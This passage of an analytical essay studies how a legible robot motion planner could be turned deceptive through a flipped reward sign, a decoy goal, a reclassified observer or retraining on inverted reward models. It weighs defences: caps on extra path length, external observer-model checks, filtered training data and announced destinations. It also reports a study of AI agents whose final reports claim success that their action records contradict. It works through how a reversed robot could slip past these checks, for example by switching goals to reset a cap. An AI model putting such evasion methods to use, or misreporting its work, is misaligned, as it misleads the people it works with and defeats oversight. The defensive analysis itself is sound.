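While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty. The two flips apparently cancelled out for that term, so the model learned to produce the continuations that people liked least while staying close to natural language. Raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem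 only afterwards.

The bug reversed the model's objective but left its fluency intact. Similarly, a saboteur reversing a legible planner would have to leave its length penalty alone. The 2019 model wasn't trying to deceive anyone, and its output made the error obvious. A reversed legible planner would be harder to notice, because the hand would still reach B every time and the robot would pass a test of whether it picks up the right bottle.

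#### A substituted goal or a reclassified observer

An operator can take these routes without changing the code if the planner accepts decoys and motives as inputs. DUBIOUS does, and the prompt that assigns a role to Kirchner and colleagues' prover works similarly. The deception can also be unintended, because a robot that mistakes a colleague for an opponent will mislead her while working as designed.

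A signalling agent can also convey false information because it was given false information. Kim and Lee's faithful translator gave the same answer as the solver in 99.8% of test problems, but the solver was right in only 57%. In most of the others, the translator must have written a neat argument for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee tried to limit this during training by flipping the sign of the reward for convincing the verifier whenever the solver was wrong. So even the honest role depends on the sign of a reward, and setting that sign correctly requires the right answer. If the answer key contained an error, training would reward the translator for defending that error.

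#### Retraining

An attacker may not need access to the finished system. Puri and Prakash point out that developers routinely download open reward models from public websites, so an attacker could offer an inverted one. A common benchmark would give developers little warning. The two inverted Llama-based models scored 79.0 and 78.5 overall, down from 83.8 before inversion, and both still beat the other reward model, which scored 77.9 unmodified. Puri and Prakash didn't train a language model on an inverted reward model, so whether this would corrupt the language model remains open.

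Retraining can also weaken a preference that the developers meant to keep, even when nobody intends harm. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the Llama-based model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. The model had never preferred the harmful answer in the test pairs before, but after this training it did so in 9.5% of them, which is still far from a reversal. They suggest that the politer answers may have been less specific and more reassuring, as the harmful ones were.

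### The effect on trust

Dragan and colleagues also measured how one deception changed people's opinion of the robot in the study where 12 people tried to grab a bottle before a robot arm could reach it. Players scored higher the faster they took the right bottle. In two practice rounds, the arm moved predictably, once to each bottle. The researchers then shifted the bottles slightly, and the arm made one deceptive reach. Before and after that round, the players rated the robot from 1 to 7 on four qualities.

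Their trust in the robot fell significantly ($p < 0.01$), while they rated it a more skilled adversary ($p < 0.001$). They also found it more engaging ($p = 0.032$), but this result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 0.75-point rise in their rating of its intelligence was not significant.

The seven players who thought the deception was intentional changed their ratings more than the five who did not, though the comparison is tentative because the groups are so small. Two of the five believed that a programmer had designed the movement by hand. This fits earlier studies of robots in games, where people tended to see deception as a malfunction unless it was very obvious.

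The robot broke no rule of the game, and one player who thought the deception was intentional said this was why his trust had not fallen. Others agreed that the robot had played fairly but trusted it less because they now knew it could trick them. They objected to what the robot could do, and a robot that signals honestly could face the same objection if people learn how easily someone could reverse its signals.

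The evidence for this is thin. The players learned about the ability by falling for it, and the study had no group that only heard about it. It also had no group that lost to an honest robot, so some of the fall in trust could come from losing. After the deceptive reach, the researchers asked players whether the robot had seemed to be going for the other bottle and, if so, whether this was intentional. If these questions came before the final ratings, as the description suggests, they may have encouraged distrust.

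An honest robot should also be less informative to an observer who knows that someone could have reversed it, even if nobody ever does. Suppose the two bottles are equally likely to be the robot's target, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has reversed the robot so that it always starts towards the wrong one. If the hand starts towards B, she can be only 90% sure that B is the target, however exaggerated the movement is. She can be surer only when the hand is so close to B that a feint would already have turned back.

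## Designs that make the reversal harder

Designers could give an observer more reason to trust a robot's early signals by making the reversal harder or by restricting what a reversed robot can do. None of the studies described so far tested whether a design resists reversal. Some of the designs compared here exist in published planners that researchers built for other purposes. The estimates of how well the designs would resist reversal come from reasoning about the observer model, mostly in the two-bottle example with path length as the cost.

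### Efficient motion only

A robot can take the most efficient path without planning for the person watching. Its objective then has no term for her belief, so an intruder can't make it deceptive by flipping a sign. Changing its goal would send the hand openly to the wrong bottle, which is a fault but not deception. To get deception, the intruder would have to add an observer model and a belief term. Dragan and colleagues published both, so this takes work and access but no secret knowledge.

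The drawback is a weaker signal. A direct first step gives B a probability of 0.69, compared with 0.77 for the sideways step. People seem to care about such differences. Persiani and Hellström cite an earlier user study in which people significantly preferred legible plans to both the most efficient plans and plans that only avoided obstacles.

Designing a robot to minimise only its own effort makes the reversal harder, but its motion can still mislead observers unintentionally. *Legibot* (2024), which presents a legible planner for service robots, compares its paths with a standard planner's and warns that the standard path's misdirection may confuse observers.

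Designers can recover some of the lost information about an agent's goal by changing its environment. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) covers methods that alter an environment so that an observer can infer an agent's goal as soon as possible. One method minimises the "worst case distinctiveness", the longest opening sequence of actions that plans for two different goals share. In one example, an agent can move up four times before its actions reveal its goal.

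If the two bottles were on opposite sides of the hand, each still 5 units away, a direct first step would give B a probability of 0.88, compared with at most 0.77 for a first step of the same length in the original layout. A first step toward the wrong bottle would then make the trip 40% longer. But the measure covers only the plans the designer has considered, so an agent that takes a longer route can hide its goal for longer.

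### One goal for the destination and the signal

A designer can define a legible planner's score so that the goal is always the endpoint of the path, which leaves no separate goal input to replace with a decoy. Anyone who changes the goal then also changes the destination, so the robot clearly signals the wrong bottle and goes to it.

This design stops an intruder from substituting a decoy goal but not from flipping the sign, which makes the planner lower the observer's belief in the place where the path ends. With only two goals and the usual score, the two changes are equivalent, so an intruder who can't substitute a goal can flip the sign to the same effect. The design helps more with three or more goals, where it stops an intruder from choosing which wrong goal the observer believes in.

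A designer could protect the sign in a similar way by storing the weight on the belief term as $e^w$, which is always positive. Changing $w$ from 1 to −1 would reduce the weight from 2.72 to 0.37, so the robot would signal less but wouldn't mislead. DUBIOUS, the planner that Yammanuru and colleagues built for observers with different motives, could limit the motives to values from 0 to 1. A robot that mistook a colleague for an opponent would then ignore her, but it could no longer hide anything from real opponents.

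These measures protect against wrong settings but not against someone who edits the code. They wouldn't have prevented the 2019 language-model bug, which was a mistake in the code.

Using a single variable would also rule out some honest signals. In Goyal and colleagues' hallway, the robot's destination was the end of the corridor, but walkers needed to know which side it would pass on. A more general rule would tie each signal to the later event it predicts, such as the side the robot passes on.

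### A cap on extra length

Dragan and Srinivasa cap the total cost of a legible path to keep the motion understandable. In their later work on deception, Dragan and colleagues reused the mathematics of this cap to keep the arm clear of obstacles, not to limit deception.

Suppose a designer lets the trip to B be at most 10% longer than the direct one. This cap allows the legible sidestep, which adds 9%, and rules out its mirror image, which adds 33%. But the hand can still mislead the observer by moving 0.6 units straight towards A and then turning to B, which adds only 9%. This path lowers the probability the observer assigns to B to 0.39, and the observer favours A for the first fifth of the trip.

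The observer's formula shows how much deception a cap permits. Let $E$ be the most extra cost that the cap allows. The hand's progress towards A can't be greater than the cost of its path so far, because the path would then be part of a route to A that is cheaper than the cheapest one. Its progress towards B is at least the cost of the path so far minus $E$. The two therefore differ by at most $E$ in A's favour, and since the posterior depends only on this difference,

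$$\frac{P_t(A)}{P_t(B)} \;\le\; e^{E}\,\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The same limit applies to every wrong goal, however many there are, and to layouts with obstacles that the observer knows about. The table shows the limit for the two bottles alongside the best signal an honest robot can give under the same cap.

| Cap on extra length | Highest belief in B after an honest first unit | Highest belief in A that a reversed robot can produce |
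|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 4% | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 33% | 0.77 | 0.84 |

A 4% cap is much better here than a 10% cap, because the honest robot loses almost nothing and the reversed robot can barely make A look likelier than B. Turning the first step slightly away from A changes the observer's belief in proportion to the angle but adds length only in proportion to the angle's square, so a small honest exaggeration makes the path only very slightly longer.

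The results are much worse when the bottles are close together. With A at $(-0.5, 5)$ and B at $(0.5, 5)$, the sidestep adds 20% and its mirror image adds 24%, so a cap barely separates them. A cap that just allows the sidestep also lets a reversed hand go to A before crossing to B, because the two trips are exactly the same length. The sidestep raises belief in B only to 0.55, while the visit to A raises belief in A to 0.73, and a real person who watched the hand reach A would probably be surer than that.

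A percentage is also a poor way to set the cap, because the limit on belief depends on the absolute extra cost. On a table ten times as large, a 4% cap would allow 2 extra units and let belief in A reach 0.88. The designer has to know how strictly the observer expects efficiency. If the observer is twice as strict as the formula assumes, the exponent doubles, and a 10% cap in the original layout lets belief in A reach 0.73 instead of 0.62.

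Capping total squared speed, as Dragan and Srinivasa do, separates honest and misleading paths more sharply. In the original layout, a cap 4% above the straight path's total lets the honest hand be 1 unit to the right of the middle after a fifth of the time. Under the same cap, a reversed hand can go at most 0.08 units to the left and must be back on B's side after a tenth of the time. But this cap also loses most of its effect when the bottles are close together, because being 1 unit to the right after a fifth of the time then raises the total by 20%, while being 1 unit to the left raises it by 30%.

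A cap on path length restricts hiding the goal less than it restricts misleading the observer about it. Under the 10% cap, the hand can go straight up the middle for 1.75 units, almost a third of the trip, before it has to turn towards B. Under the 4% cap, it can do so for 0.85 units.

The cap has to apply to the whole trip, because small deviations could add up if it applied separately to each stretch of planned motion. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead and varies the weight on deception as it goes, with one schedule that exaggerates most strongly at the start. The robot therefore needs a running total, which is difficult to manage when its goal legitimately changes. If the person takes bottle B, the robot should be free to turn to A, but if the total restarts with each new goal, a reversed robot could get around the cap by declaring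 A as its goal and then switching.

Capping exaggeration probably reduces legibility very little, since Dragan and Srinivasa found no benefit from exaggerating beyond a certain point. But they did not test a reversed planner.

An intruder who can edit the planner to flip the sign could also remove the cap. The cap would be more secure in the controller that drives the arm's motors, if the intruder can't reach that controller. There it would also limit a retrained network, because it checks the arm's movement rather than the network's weights.

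### When a signal is worth faking

Economists have studied why some signals stay believable even though the sender might gain by faking them. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considers employers who can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. He shows that employers can use education to tell applicants apart only if it costs the less productive ones more. Otherwise everyone would acquire the same amount, and employers would learn nothing from it.

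In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. An amount $y$ of education costs the first group $y$ and the second $y/2$. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers get no education if $2 - y^* < 1$, and the more productive ones get $y^*$ if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both conditions hold whenever $y^*$ is between 1 and 2, and the employer then judges every applicant correctly.

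The 1-unit sidestep works similarly. It adds 0.47 units of travel for an honest robot, while its mirror image adds 1.66 for a misleading one. Suppose being believed is worth $v$ units of travel to a robot. If $v$ is between 0.47 and 1.66, signaling is worthwhile for honest robots but not for misleading ones, so the observer can trust the signal. If $v$ is larger, she should ask for a larger sidestep. A 3-unit sidestep adds 2 units of travel for an honest robot and 5.21 for a misleading one. When the bottles are close together, the range of $v$ that works for the 1-unit sidestep shrinks to between 1.00 and 1.20, which is why a cap barely works there.

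Requiring stronger signals burdens honest senders. In Spence's model, raising $y^*$ from 1.1 to 1.9 leaves the employer no better informed, but productive workers have to pay for more education. Similarly, an observer who demands a large sidestep makes every honest trip longer.

The comparison also shows where penalties fail as a defence. Spence's applicants pay for their own education, but an intruder doesn't pay for the robot's travel and can delete the length penalty from its objective. A hard cap works regardless of how much extra travel the intruder would accept. The same is true of a physical commitment, such as the key that opens only one door in Strouse and colleagues' game. If a robot had to pick up a bottle-specific gripper before reaching for a bottle, the gripper would be a signal that is very hard to fake, though the robot would lose time whenever its goal changed.

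Spence distinguishes signals, which job applicants can change, from indices such as age, which they can't. The final position of a robot's hand is close to an index, because a robot that needs bottle B has to end up there. A check on honesty can therefore use the hand's final position.

### A second observer model as a check

A designer can run a second observer model outside the planner. It tracks the hand, calculates the posterior at each moment, and compares the goal that the movement suggested with the goal that the hand reached. If the hand makes the mirror-image sidestep and ends at B, the check shows that A was the more probable goal for 36% of the trip. Because the check uses only the hand's movement, it can catch a reversal however it was made, including by retraining that leaves no visible trace in a network's weights. An observer model inside the planner can catch accidental deception,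 but it would fail along with the planner. The external check is a proposal based on the published models.

The check's main weakness is that it may respond too late. With a misleading path like those that Suttle and colleagues plan, the mismatch is certain only after the agent turns away from the decoy, and by then the person may already have reached for the wrong bottle. The check can respond sooner if the arm's controller gives it the intended destination at the start. It could then stop the hand as soon as A looked like the more likely destination, unless the intruder had also changed the destination that the controller reports.

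#### Obstacles and false alarms

Suppose a tray forces the hand to go through $(-1, 0)$ on the way to either bottle. If the check doesn't include the tray, it calculates a probability of 0.23 for B and raises an alarm. With the tray included, it calculates 0.50, because both bottles require the same detour. The first alarm is false only if the person can see the tray. If she can't, she believes the hand is going to A, even though nobody has reversed the robot.

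Rare reversals make false alarms a serious problem. If one robot in 1,000 is reversed and always triggers the alarm, and honest robots trigger it on 5% of trips, only 2% of first-trip alarms will come from a reversed robot. Repeated trips help, because over 20 trips an honest robot should trigger about one alarm and a robot that always deceives should trigger 20. But a tray that stays on the table will cause the same false alarm every time, so someone also has to look for ordinary causes. A robot that deceives on only one trip in 20 raises the expected count from one alarm to about two, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

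#### Hiding

A hand that moves up the middle never makes A more likely than B, so a check for wrong beliefs will miss it. The check could also flag a posterior that stays near 0.5, but a direct path to one of two close bottles would trigger it too. With the bottles 1 unit apart, a hand moving directly to B has raised the posterior for B only to 0.52 by the halfway point.

Comparing each movement with the direct path in the same layout works better than a fixed threshold. In the original layout, a direct path gives B a probability of 0.74 a quarter of the way through the trip, so a posterior of 0.5 stands out. When the bottles are close together, a posterior of 0.5 doesn't stand out, but a direct path there would give the observer hardly any more information.

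#### Tasks with no visible end

A robot patrolling a building doesn't arrive at a final goal, so there is nothing to compare its signals with. The designer has to divide the work into shorter commitments, such as which room comes next, and check the signals against each one.

Other tasks have a result that the user can't see. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) considers AI agents that carry out a task for a user and then write a final report. The user sees the report but not the full record of the agent's actions and their outcomes. A separate judge model evaluates either the record or the report against the user's goal. The agent counts as deceptive if its report suggests a success that is inconsistent with the record. The definition requires only that the agent exploits how little the user can see, not that it has a maliciously learned policy.

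This also compares what an agent conveyed with what it did, but uses the record instead of the final position. It works only if the record is complete and the agent can't alter it. The judge can also make mistakes, whereas it is usually easy to tell which bottle a hand is holding.

### Leaving misleading movements out of training

The paths that Shi and colleagues used to train their generator probably include misleading ones. A designer could remove every training path on which the true goal comes to look less likely than another goal, then rank and label the rest. The lowest label would then correspond to the least legible of the honest paths. The network would have no setting for deception, and the most legible paths would stay in the training set, so the change should do little harm to honest signalling.

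Shi and colleagues train the network that draws a path separately from the one that turns it into robot movements. Cleaning only the first network's training data leaves a gap, because an intruder can bypass that network and give the second one a misleading path directly.

The other gap is that an intruder can ask for a legible path to A and change the goal to B halfway. Each half resembles ordinary robot movement, but together they form a feint. The second network receives only the current goal, the path and a short history of recent positions, so it probably couldn't recognise the change as a trick. Blocking this would require a rule outside the network that limits how often and how late the goal may change.

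Further training could also restore the misleading paths the designer left out. These paths are easy to make, because anyone could repeat the steps Shi and colleagues used to build their training set. They did not retrain the generator, so it is unknown how many misleading examples it would need.

The closest evidence is that 1,000 examples reversed Puri and Prakash's reward models. A path generator may need fewer, because it has already learned to reach towards both bottles, or more, because it has never seen a path that combines the two. A simple, direct test would be to train one generator with misleading paths and one without, then count how many further examples each needs before it misleads reliably. If the numbers were close, leaving out the misleading paths would offer little protection against anyone able to retrain the network.

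### Messages that later actions can contradict

A robot can also say where it is going. Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, extend their earlier model so that the agent chooses an action and a message, possibly empty, at every step. The observer updates her belief based on both, so either can correct the impression the other gives.

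In their maze example, five possible goals differ in colour and shape. The agent first moves north-east, which makes two of the goals unlikely. It then sends the message "green", which makes one of the remaining three unlikely, and finally "square", which leaves one likely goal. It waits before sending "green" because one of the goals it has to rule out is also green, so its movement has to rule that one out. Movement and messages together identify the goal better than either would alone.

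A message helps an observer worried about deception because it makes a definite claim. When a robot arm misled people with a feint, some of them attributed its odd path to the way the arm had to move. It is harder to excuse a robot this way if it says "I am taking the right-hand bottle" and then takes the left-hand one.

But messages can also make deception easier. Miura and Zilberstein's observer expects a correct message with probability 0.4, an incorrect one with probability 0.1 and none otherwise. If the only messages are "left" and "right", even a false message quadruples the observer's odds on the bottle it names.

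| Message | Belief in B after the step | Extra length of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| "Right" (true) | 0.90 | 0% |
| None | 0.69 | 0% |
| "Left" (false) | 0.36 | 0% |

One false word misleads the observer more than the 0.6-unit feint does, without lengthening the trip. As the hand moves, she corrects her guess, and B becomes the leading candidate again after about 1.6 units. But the model treats every message as new evidence. If the robot says "left" five times, she still gives B a probability of only 0.28 when the hand is already there. A person would probably count the repeated message once and trust what she saw when the hand touched the bottle.

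In Miura and Zilberstein's test problems, every message has a cost, but they describe no extra cost for false ones. Spence's argument implies that the cost alone can't separate honest agents from misleading ones. Their planner also works for an agent that wants to hide. In half of the 60 maze problems, they rewarded the agent for keeping the observer uncertain. They haven't tested their observer on people and leave user studies to future work.

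A false message therefore has to lead to a later penalty, which requires someone to notice it. Another of Miura and Zilberstein's examples shows why noticing can be hard. A robot arm sorts rubbish and can announce which bin it intends to use, but it sometimes drops an item in the wrong one. In their tests, the arm's success rate ranges from 30% to 80%. At 80%, an honest robot has only a 0.03% chance of missing the announced bin five times in a row, so five misses are strong evidence that something is wrong. At 30%, that chance rises to 17%, and five misses are only weak evidence.

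Even an obvious mismatch between a signal and the motion that follows can appear too late. In the driving example, a car has to pass an obstacle while another car approaches, and the first car can flash its headlights to show whether it will give way. If it signals that it will wait and then drives on, the other driver finds out only when both cars are already in the gap.

A penalty also doesn't deter everyone. Spence points out that people who appear in a market repeatedly can invest in a reputation for reliable signals, whereas job applicants appear too rarely to do so. A robot that works with the same people for months could have such a reputation, but an intruder who needs to deceive them only once wouldn't care about losing it. An automatic response, such as stopping the robot after the first contradiction, would work better, though it would only limit the damage to one deception.

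### Statements that can't be false

Economists also study information that the sender can withhold but not falsify. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom started this line of work in 1981. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) surveys the resulting "persuasion games", in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence their actions.

The basic argument is that if sellers can prove their products are good, buyers will suspect any product whose seller says nothing. The seller with the best product therefore discloses its quality. The seller with the next best product then has a reason to do the same, because buyers would otherwise group it with the worse ones, and this continues until only the worst product remains undisclosed.

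A robot arm's controller could announce the destination it receives, with the planner unable to change the announcement. The controller could also keep the hand from closing around any other bottle until it had announced a change. An intruder who flipped the sign of the planner's objective could still bend the path, but the observer would know the destination from the start.

If honest robots always made this announcement, the observer could infer from silence that the robot wasn't behaving as an honest one should. She still wouldn't know which bottle it wanted, because a robot hiding a trip to A and one hiding a trip to B would both stay silent. The argument about sellers doesn't apply here, because it depends on each seller having a reason to separate itself from worse ones, and neither of these robots gains by speaking.

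This protection depends on the controller being harder for an intruder to reach than the planner. An intruder who controlled both could make the robot announce one bottle and take the other. If an operator entered the wrong destination, the robot would reach for the wrong place, but its announcement would still correctly state where the hand was going.

### The designs against the four routes

The most robust designs stay outside the planner and restrict or check what the robot does. A tight cap keeps a reversed robot from strongly misleading the observer, a separate observer model can detect the smaller deceptions that the cap still allows, and an announced destination gives that model a specific goal to check the robot's motion against. These designs also fail in different conditions, since the cap is weakest when goals are close together and the check is weakest when there are many obstacles.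 The table's entries are judgements based on the model and the mechanisms, not experimental results.

| Design | Changed sign | Substituted goal | Reclassified observer | Retraining | Published form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient motion only | No belief term to reverse | Robot openly goes to the wrong goal | No motive to change | Intruder must add deception from scratch | Standard planners |
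| One goal for destination and signal | No protection | Blocks it | No protection unless motives can't be negative | No protection | None; a change to existing planners |
| Cap on extra length | Limits false belief; weak for close goals | Same limit if a new goal doesn't reset the total | Same limit | Same limit if the cap is outside the network | A cap on motion cost, to keep motion understandable |
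| Separate observer model | Detects it, often late | Detects it, often late | Detects it, often late | Detects it if the model is outside the network | Judge models for agents' reports; none for motion |
| Training without misleading paths | Removes the setting for deception | Fails if the goal changes midway | Removes the setting for deception | Probably weak; untested | A generator trained on the full range |
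| Messages checked against actions | Exposes false messages after the event | Same, or prevents it if the controller announces the real destination | Same as for a changed sign | Same if the check is outside the network | A planner with messages but no extra cost for false ones |
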